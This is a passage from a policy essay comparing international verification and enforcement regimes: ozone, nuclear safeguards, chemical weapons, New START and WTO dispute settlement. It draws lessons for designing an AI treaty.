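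Substitutes for CFCs arrived early and cost little more. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83–0, but later warned President Clinton against the Kyoto Protocol. Cheap substitutes made Montreal's trade ban credible, because the countries that imposed it could do without the banned goods. A similar ban on fossil fuels would seriously harm many of the countries enforcing it. Cheap substitutes also kept Montreal's fund affordable. Its donors budgeted under $1 billion for three years, while developed countries agreed in 2024 to lead in raising $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035.

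Air samples could reveal unreported CFC-11 emissions because the gas has no natural source and stays in the air for about fifty years. An unexplained surplus therefore means that somebody is emitting it. Carbon dioxide also comes from forests, soils and oceans, in amounts far larger than most countries' emissions, so it is difficult to prove from air samples alone that a particular government has under-reported. Climate inventories therefore rely mostly on national records of the fuel burned. Air samples cannot detect an AI training run, but training depends on advanced chips, which, like CFCs, are made by few companies.

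Licensing, later deadlines for poorer states, tightening the rules by vote and comparing one country's exports with another's imports depend much less on chemistry. They require a product that customs officers can recognise and a government willing to keep records. China had a licensing system and international funding, but foam makers in Shandong and Hebei still went back to CFC-11 because the legal alternatives cost somewhat more.

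## Nuclear material and chemicals: national accounting under international inspection

The Montreal Protocol relies on figures that governments report about their own industries, and independent air samples were needed to expose production missing from those figures. Nuclear safeguards, the usual model for proposals for an international AI agency, have outside checks built in. Each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit its plants to audit those accounts. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar method to private companies.

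### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its accounts

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five members that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection rules by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they keep the right to nuclear energy. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

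Each non-nuclear state sets out the details in a separate agreement with the IAEA, based on a standard model from 1971. The agreement requires the state to run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. National law obliges the operators of reactors and fuel plants to weigh, analyse and record what they hold, and a national authority sends the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the operators' books with the state's reports and take their own measurements. These measurements matter because an inspector who only reads the regulator's files adds nothing to what the regulator already knows, as the detection model in the first section showed.

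The accounts cover one "material balance area" at a time, usually a plant or part of one. For each period between stocktakings, the calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships out 35 kg and counts 102 kg at the end. It should have 105 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, so the 3 kg gap is less than half a significant quantity.

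A gap can appear without theft, because every measurement has some error and plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste. If the errors in this plant's balance have a standard deviation of 2 kg, the balance would show a gap of 3 kg or more about 7 percent of the time even if nothing had been lost. Inspectors could limit false alarms to 5 percent by investigating only gaps above 3.3 kg. They would then have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 6.6 kg, which is below the 8 kg that concerns them.

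The same method works poorly at large plants. If a plant's throughput raises the standard deviation to 10 kg, the loss that inspectors can detect with the same confidence rises to 33 kg, or about four significant quantities. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. Officials later cut the figure to 59 kg after recalculating how much plutonium had gone into waste and how much the spent fuel had originally contained. Nobody seriously suspected Japan of building a bomb, but inspectors could not have ruled it out from the accounts alone. They therefore also use seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

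Inspectors check stored material by random sampling. If a store held 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a government that wanted 8 kg could empty four of them. Inspectors who opened 20 cans would find at least one empty can about 60 percent of the time, and opening 44 would raise the chance to just over 90 percent. The government could instead take 80 grams from every can, so inspectors also need to measure some cans precisely. A 60 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating in the first section's basic example, where the threshold was 40 percent, but only if the state expected a penalty for being caught.

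Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, added a further check in 1991. Their joint agency sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, alongside IAEA inspectors.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found the accounts in order, but the accounts did not cover the nuclear weapons work Iraq was doing in other buildings on the same site and at places it had never declared. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from fuel under safeguards.

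The world learned the scale of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers there. The IAEA already had the right to request "special inspections" at undeclared places, but it had little information about where to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a system that focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq's near-success led governments to strengthen that system.

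The main result was the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its factories that make centrifuge parts and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol also makes it politically easier for them to follow up tips from national intelligence agencies.

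According to Baker, safeguards with an Additional Protocol have had no known major failure, though a secret plant that nobody has found would not appear in the record. States with the most to hide can also decline the protocol. In older figures from Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project, the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries with the protocol and was still evaluating 60 others. In 45 countries without it, the agency could reach that conclusion only for declared material.

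### From the IAEA's board to the Security Council

Inspectors report what they find, and the IAEA's Board of Governors judges whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. Thirteen of the board's 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the IAEA's full membership elects the other 22, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*, a review of security agreements by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024). The board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the IAEA, can order trade restrictions, freeze assets or authorise force.

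Once the Council orders sanctions, each UN member must carry them out through its own laws and report back. National governments therefore handle both the initial accounting and the final enforcement, with two international bodies acting in between. A majority of the board can find a state in breach even if Russia or China objects, but either country can veto a penalty in the Council, as can the United States, Britain or France.

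### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated several operations over several years, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency asked to inspect two undeclared waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to reconsider.

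In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret effort to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month. The board again reported North Korea to the Council, which again imposed no penalty.

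UN sanctions began only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test and 14 years after inspectors found the discrepancy. The Council tightened them after later tests, and by 2017 they banned most of the country's main exports and capped its oil imports. By then North Korea had thermonuclear weapons or something close to them. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, and 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team.

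North Korea is therefore poor evidence against inspection. After only a few months of access, inspectors caught a false declaration about material measured in grams. The consequences for North Korea were the weak part, because they came too late to prevent a bomb and have not persuaded it to give the bomb up.

### Iran

An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can fuel either reactors or bombs, and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran refused. The sanctions helped produce a deal in 2015, under which Iran accepted tight limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief.

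The deal included an unusual way around the veto. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and Iran's allies could not use their own vetoes to stop this.

The deal also depended on the other side keeping its promises. The United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors were still finding that Iran complied. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In the earlier model, R is a state's payoff when both sides keep to the agreement. The American exit sharply reduced Iran's R, and inspection cannot make up for such a loss.

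On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The case concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Western officials suspect came from a weapons programme before 2003. On the same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that morning, and the United States later joined in. In November 2026, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

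After the attacks, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. That law directly conflicted with a treaty duty, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention a state cannot use its national law to excuse breaking a treaty. Iran argues that the bombing caused the breach and that safe access to the damaged sites is impossible. The first argument has some force, because no safeguards agreement was written for inspections carried out between air raids. The second is weaker, because the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, sees no technical obstacle and Iran has itself offered to readmit inspectors as part of a diplomatic settlement.

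Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 nuclear deal's procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025. Russia and China do not recognise the sanctions. Russia holds that the resolution behind the deal expired that October, ending the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The procedure had removed the veto over restoring sanctions but not over monitoring them. The Council needed consensus to appoint an expert panel and never reached it, and on 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Because of the dispute, the Council had also gone eight months by August without agreeing on leaders for its 2026 committees, according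 to Massoud (2026) in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

A new war that began on 28 February 2026 also damaged nuclear facilities. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. They did not resume at the bombed sites, and by September the two countries were exchanging strikes again.

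On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the referral to Iran's failure to cooperate over the old uranium traces, while the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) emphasises Iran's refusal to admit inspectors since the bombing. According to both, Russia and China will probably prevent new penalties. In a joint statement with Iran, the two countries said the referral "lacks a legal basis".

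Iran's last verified stock included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran's stock equals between ten and eleven significant quantities, consistent with Grossi's warning that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the stock is since June 2025. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

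Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep its work confidential, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports. This is an extreme case of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control, since information that reassures a rival can also help it choose targets. Because of the bombing, inspectors lost track of a stockpile they had been measuring regularly.

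By late November, Iran's nuclear chief was insisting that the IAEA condemn the attacks before inspectors could return, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026). The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) that Iranian lawmakers had also drafted several bills to leave the NPT and were waiting for a decision from the country's leaders. To withdraw, a state need only give three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind its decision, and Iran could easily name such events.

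### Resolution 1540: national laws by order of the Council

In 2004 the Security Council used its binding powers differently. Investigators had just exposed a smuggling network, run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, that had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Existing treaties mostly restrained governments, and many countries had no law against a private person trading in such equipment.

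Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to outlaw efforts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and secure sensitive materials, police their borders and control exports. The UN Charter already obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, so no state had to sign or ratify the resolution. This avoided the years that usually pass between agreement on a treaty's text and its entry into force.

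Critics objected that 15 governments were legislating for the whole world, including countries that had no vote. The Council can also legislate only when its five permanent members agree, so it is hard to imagine such a resolution seriously restraining one of them.

Resolution 1540 places a duty on every state, but the results have been uneven. Almost all states have sent at least one report to the committee that oversees the resolution, and many have passed new export and border controls. The reports provide a good deal of information, but the resolution asks for "appropriate effective" laws without defining them. The committee can match governments that need help with those that offer it, but it does not rate countries or punish them, so states face almost no judgement of their compliance and no regular consequence for falling short.

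### Inspection between rivals: New START

The United States and Russia checked each other's arsenals rather than leaving this to an international agency. Their early agreements, from 1972, relied on satellites alone. From the late 1980s they also exchanged data and sent inspectors, first for intermediate-range missiles and then for the more sensitive long-range ones. Baker sees the same pattern across nuclear arms control, where every strong verification system grew out of a weaker one.

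New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged figures on the number, type and location of their weapons, and each weapon had its own identifying number. Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

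A commission of American and Russian officials handled disputes under New START, but it could act only by consensus. The treaty had a precise standard and excellent information but no independent judge. If one side breached it, the other could stop complying as well. That had already happened with an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

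For about nine years, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear weapons under New START, continuing even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The United States responded by withholding data and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but neither could now confirm the other's claim on the ground. A wider conflict had kept the inspections from resuming, and no clause in the treaty could have prevented that.

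New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. When it expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest nuclear arsenals were left without a binding limit or a right of inspection. Each side can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but satellites cannot show how many warheads each missile carries. The crisis hotline and a 1988 agreement to notify each other of long-range missile launches do not depend on New START. The NPT's duty to negotiate on disarmament also remains, but it has no deadline or numerical target.

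### Chemical companies under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 of its members. It also has to deal with ordinary industry's use of many of the ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Private companies hold most of these chemicals, as they hold most of the computing power used for AI.

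Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make the treaty's bans part of its criminal law and set up a national authority. Companies report their production and use of listed chemicals to this authority, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors visit a selection of plants to check the declarations. The duties are stricter for more dangerous chemicals and larger amounts.

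| Category | Example | Declaration usually required above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many common products | 200 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

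A company that makes 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must therefore declare it but would not normally be inspected. If it made 15 tonnes, it could expect an inspection at 48 hours' notice. Schedule 1 covers chemicals such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use. It allows only small quantities for research, medicine and protection, under much closer control.

The OPCW has carried out around 240 industry inspections in a typical year, and roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. An average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years, though riskier plants are inspected more often. These inspections alone could hardly deter a determined cheat. National regulators have to do most of the detecting, helped by import and export declarations that the OPCW can compare.

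Industry accepted the system partly because staying out was expensive. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, a trade penalty much like the Montreal Protocol's. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention in 1997, warning that they could otherwise lose about $600 million a year in sales.

Under the convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that state's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives and may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

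No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A state that requested one would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if inspectors found nothing, it would be embarrassed and the suspect would appear innocent. It might also provoke a challenge against its own sites. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, since a cheating state cannot be sure that nobody will use it. But after almost 30 years without a request, even a well-founded one would look like a hostile act.

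### The president's right to refuse

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspectors did not begin visiting American companies until 2000. For about three years the country breached its duty to declare its chemical industry and open it to inspection, while inspectors were already visiting plants in Europe and Japan.

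Congress also wrote its own exceptions into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The president may refuse an inspection of any American facility if it might threaten national security, although the treaty gives no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The act bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country, which weakens independent analysis. If American officials used these exceptions, they would be following the statute but putting the United States in breach of the convention.

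The act made the treaty enforceable against American companies, but the power it gave the president made the treaty less enforceable against the American government. Although no challenge inspection has tested that power, other governments could cite it to refuse if the United States ever demanded access to one of their sites.

### Syria and a way round the veto

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But attacks with chlorine and sarin continued, and inspectors found gaps in the declaration. A joint UN–OPCW team blamed the government for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia blocked the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council.

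The OPCW's members then took over the task, voting 82 to 24 in 2018 to let the organisation identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. In 2021, after its investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, the members suspended Syria's voting rights. No state has a veto in the OPCW, so Russia could not block either decision. But the suspension did the Syrian government very little harm, and heavier measures, such as sanctions binding on every country, still needed the Security Council's approval.

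### Rules that their enforcers escape

Many non-nuclear states complain that the NPT's strictest rules do not apply to the countries most active in enforcing them. The five recognised nuclear powers admit IAEA inspectors only to selected facilities, under voluntary agreements that let them withdraw material from safeguards (NEI Magazine, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). In practice, they also hold five of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, and they have all five vetoes in the Security Council. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never joined the treaty, so they never promised to give them up. Iran can point out that Israel, which has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, bombed facilities that inspectors were monitoring.

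Defenders of the treaty reply that non-nuclear states had good reasons to accept the inequality. A country that gives up nuclear weapons wants to know that its neighbours have done the same, and inspecting those neighbours provides that assurance whatever the great powers do. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might soon have the bomb, and today nine do. The nuclear powers have also partly kept their side of the bargain by cutting the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Abolishing inspections would not reduce the number that remain.

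The reply is a good reason to keep safeguards, but it does not address the complaint about disarmament. Most of the reductions came in the years after the Cold War, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons has lapsed. In Grant and Keohane's account, accountability requires both sides to accept the standards, and those who apply them, as legitimate. When governments stop accepting them, inspectors can lose access. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out any extension of its safeguards duties until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Egypt has long refused the Additional Protocol while Israel remains outside the NPT.

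## Trade: binding rulings and authorised retaliation

Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto the heaviest penalties for breaking the nuclear and chemical treaties. The founders of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995 and has 166 members, gave no government that power over trade rulings. Until December 2019, a member that lost a case could not block the result, and if it ignored the ruling it could lose sales in the winner's market. The system sometimes changed even American policy, until the United States disabled it by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges.

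### From complaint to penalty

The WTO agreements limit tariffs, subsidies and discrimination against foreign goods. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, for example, a member that lowers a tariff for one member must generally lower it for all. Each member must bring its laws, regulations and administrative procedures into line with the agreements, and other members can challenge a statute before officials have applied it. But a WTO ruling does not change national law by itself. The US statute implementing the agreements gives US law priority in a conflict, and EU courts generally refuse to strike down EU laws on WTO grounds. A government that loses a case has to get the offending rule changed at home, and it can cite the threat of a penalty when arguing for the change.

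Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the members meet as the Dispute Settlement Body, which sets up panels, adopts their reports and authorises retaliation. A complaint begins with consultations. If these do not settle it within 60 days, the complainant can request a panel, usually of three trade experts. The accused government can block the first request but not the second. The United States blocked Brazil's first request on 24 November 2026, in a case about extra duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on Brazilian goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

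Either side can appeal a panel's legal findings to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, three of whom hear each case. The final ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The loser then has a "reasonable period" to comply, normally up to 15 months, and a panel decides any dispute about whether it has complied. If the loser neither complies nor agrees on compensation, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The members can refuse only if they all agree, though the loser can ask arbitrators to review the amount of retaliation.

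The injured state has to carry out the penalty itself, which favours large economies. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005, and arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year. But an island of about 100,000 people could hardly hurt the United States with tariffs, and the restrictions remain. Even a large complainant can be left waiting when the sums are small. In 2000 a panel found that American law wrongly let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. The United States still files regular progress reports, and EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) shows that the EU was still asking for a solution.

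Retaliation normally cannot exceed the harm to the complaining state, and it does not cover losses from before the compliance deadline. Tijmes finds in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations* that WTO adjudicators treat compliance as the general purpose of retaliation but give more weight to restoring the balance of trade when they set the level of retaliation.

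The first section's model shows how this cap weakens deterrence. If h is the size of the penalty, a state that is caught gets T − h, and the detection threshold becomes

p ≥ (T − R)/h.

With R = 3 and T = 5, a penalty of 5 gives the earlier threshold of 0.4. If the penalty is below 2, even certain detection fails to deter, because a state that gets caught still does better than one that complies. A penalty limited to the victim's loss therefore works only if that loss is at least as large as the offender's gain. This may be true of an ordinary tariff, but is less likely for a secret lead in frontier AI, which could be worth far more than any trade loss another country could prove.

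The threat of retaliation has worked against the United States. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the tariffs in November 2003, and the EU prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing many that were produced in politically contested states. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month of the ruling.

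### Twelve years over cotton

In September 2002 Brazil complained that American subsidies were encouraging farmers to grow too much cotton and pushing down the world price. A panel largely agreed in September 2004, the Appellate Body upheld the main findings on 3 March 2005, and the WTO's members adopted the ruling on 21 March. The United States had until July to withdraw the subsidies that WTO rules prohibit outright, such as those tied to exports, and until September to deal with the rest.

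Congress repealed a programme in 2006 that had paid mills and exporters to buy American cotton, but it kept the main payments to farmers. A second panel found in 2007 that the United States had not complied, and the Appellate Body agreed in 2008. On 31 August 2009 arbitrators authorised Brazil to retaliate. The annual limit was $147.3 million for the farm payments, plus an amount that varied with the use of a programme that guaranteed export credit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The WTO Brazil-U.S. Cotton Case*.

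Brazil had asked for about $1 billion a year over the farm payments alone, arguing that they hurt growers worldwide, but the arbitrators counted only the harm to Brazil. Under this rule, a state whose breach hurts many countries faces only a small penalty unless many of them bring cases. Suppose a breach gains a state 2 units and does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over 20 countries. Each complainant can impose a penalty of 0.5 units, so it would take four complainants to cancel the gain. The harm from a dangerous AI system could be spread even more widely.

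By 2010, Brazil calculated that the variable part had raised the retaliation it could impose that year to $829 million. Brazil published a list of American goods that would face higher duties and threatened to suspend some American patents and copyrights. This gave drug and film companies, which had no stake in cotton, a reason to press for a deal. In April, shortly before the duties were due to start, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while Congress worked on a new farm bill.

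The payments stopped in October 2013. A new farm bill in February 2014 replaced the main cotton subsidies with subsidised insurance, but Brazil doubted that this was enough. The two governments settled in October 2014. The United States made a final payment of $300 million and tightened its export credit terms. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, promised not to challenge American cotton support at the WTO while the 2014 farm bill was in force. IATP, an American farm policy institute, calculates that the United States already owed about $147 million of the final payment.

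Critics see this as buying permission to break the rules. Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million* argues that the United States paid Brazil instead of ending the subsidies. This fairly describes the 2010 deal but gives too little weight to the changes Congress made. Few other international bodies could have helped Brazil obtain both money and new legislation from the world's largest economy. Still, the case took 12 years, and in 2018 Congress made cotton eligible for the main farm subsidy programmes again.

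### Reviews and advance notice

The WTO also reviews members' trade policies when nobody has filed a complaint. It reviews the EU, the United States, China and Japan every three years, the next 16 largest traders every five, and most others every seven. The WTO's staff and the government under review each write a report, and other members ask questions. Members cannot use the findings to enforce the agreements. The WTO's 2025 monitoring report, a yearly survey that accompanies the reviews, also states that it has no legal effect on members' rights and obligations. Like the reviews under the Paris Agreement, these reviews and surveys provide information and some peer pressure.

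A separate agreement, on technical barriers to trade, requires governments to send the WTO any draft product regulation that could significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. They must then allow time for comments, normally 60 days. A committee discusses objections, and many disagreements end there without a formal case.

The EU submitted its draft AI Act, a general law on AI, to the WTO in 2021 and adopted it in 2024, so other governments could comment early. There is little evidence that this changed the law much. The procedure suits rules for products that contain AI, such as cars and medical devices, better than rules for AI that companies provide online. Under WTO law, a government can also object that another country's AI law restricts trade more than necessary, but not that it is too weak, because even a country with no AI safety rules breaks no WTO duty.

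WTO members comply poorly with even their basic reporting duties. The US trade office, USTR (2025), complained of "chronic and widespread noncompliance" and said that years of monitoring in WTO committees had not made certain members more open. In 2017 the United States proposed help for poor countries that struggle to report and penalties for others that persistently fail to, but members have not accepted this. The United States is not a neutral party, but the concern is widely shared. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) lists a 2022 proposal on reporting and transparency from 57 members.

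### An appeal court without judges

A single member could block the appointment of a judge, though not a ruling, because appointments require consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body as judges' terms ended. According to METI's *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body*, a Japanese government account, only one judge remained by 11 December 2019, although a case requires three, and that judge's term ended in late 2020.

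American governments of both parties accused the Appellate Body of missing its 90-day deadline for rulings and of inventing obligations that members had never accepted, especially limits on duties against unfairly cheap imports. At the WTO meeting in November 2026, the United States said it had identified 56 examples of overreach. Some other members had shared parts of the criticism, but at the same meeting 132 members proposed, for the 102nd time, to start filling the Appellate Body's empty seats, and the United States again refused.

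A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can now suspend a case indefinitely by appealing to a court with no judges. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". The WTO counted 25 disputes with appeals awaiting a hearing at the end of 2022.

The United States did this again in 2026. China had challenged bonus tax credits that the 2022 US Inflation Reduction Act gave to clean energy projects using enough American-made material. According to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), the United States did not dispute that the bonuses broke WTO rules and argued only that they protected public morals. A WTO panel rejected this argument on 30 January, partly because American officials had promoted the law on economic grounds and partly because projects using foreign steel still received the basic credit. It recommended that the United States withdraw the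 bonuses by 1 October. The United States appealed on 23 February, and the ruling has had no legal effect since.

Other governments have escaped rulings in the same way. Indonesia did so in 2022, after the EU won a case against its restrictions on nickel ore exports. The EU did so in November 2025, after a panel ruled against some of its duties on Indonesian steel. The EU defends its appeal in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026) by arguing that the panel made serious legal errors. But any losing government can make that argument, and only a working appeal court could decide which of them are right.

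The main replacement is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which the EU and other members set up in 2020. When participants have disputes with each other, they agree to send any appeal to arbitrators and accept the result. When Vietnam joined in 2025, the arrangement covered 58 WTO members and 59.5 percent of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement*. Three more members had joined by March 2026, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). China, Japan and Britain take part, but the United States, India and Indonesia do not. The arbitrators had decided only two appeals by late 2025, though the prospect of an enforceable decision can encourage governments to settle.

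The EU has also filled part of the gap with its own law. Since 2021, it has been able to retaliate when it wins before a panel and the other government appeals to the defunct Appellate Body without agreeing to arbitration. This restores a penalty for blocking a ruling, but the EU alone decides when to apply it, and the other side has lost its chance of a final judgement.

### Can the system outlast American consent?

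The WTO's present dispute system cannot force the United States to obey a ruling. Besides the duties on Brazil, the United States imposed a 10 percent surcharge on nearly all imports in February 2026. It cited a balance-of-payments problem, although, as Naidu points out, foreign investors were readily financing its deficit. It had also told the WTO in December 2025 that the most-favoured-nation rule was unsuitable for the present era. In response, a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025) argued that Congress had written the basic trade principles into American law and that a paper from the trade office could not change them. The letter may be right about the law, but the WTO still has no appeal judges.

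The weakness has spread beyond cases involving the United States. Members brought nearly 40 new disputes in 2018. MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports only 13 in 2025, up from 10 the year before. Ministers discussed reform in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 without a meaningful result. Members have since discussed options including making panel reports final.

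Still, the system has not collapsed. In 2025 the WTO's director general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, estimated that 72 percent of world goods trade took place on most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80 percent. Some disputes still lead to serious talks. A panel issued its report on Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles in July 2026, and China and Turkey have repeatedly delayed its adoption while they seek a settlement. The United States has stayed in the organisation and has paid its overdue fees, according to the Lowy Institute's *US has finally paid its WTO fees. Now what?*

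A regime with strong penalties can therefore survive after its most powerful member withdraws consent, but mainly among the states that still accept its judgements. The penalties may even have made the judges a target. The United States had less reason to disable the Paris committee, which could not penalise it. The damage would have been harder to do if members could appoint judges by majority vote, or if judges stayed in office until replaced. Either rule would let other members obtain final rulings and act on them, though neither would compel a superpower to comply. An AI treaty could adopt such rules from the start, but the United States or China might then refuse to join.

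### The security exception

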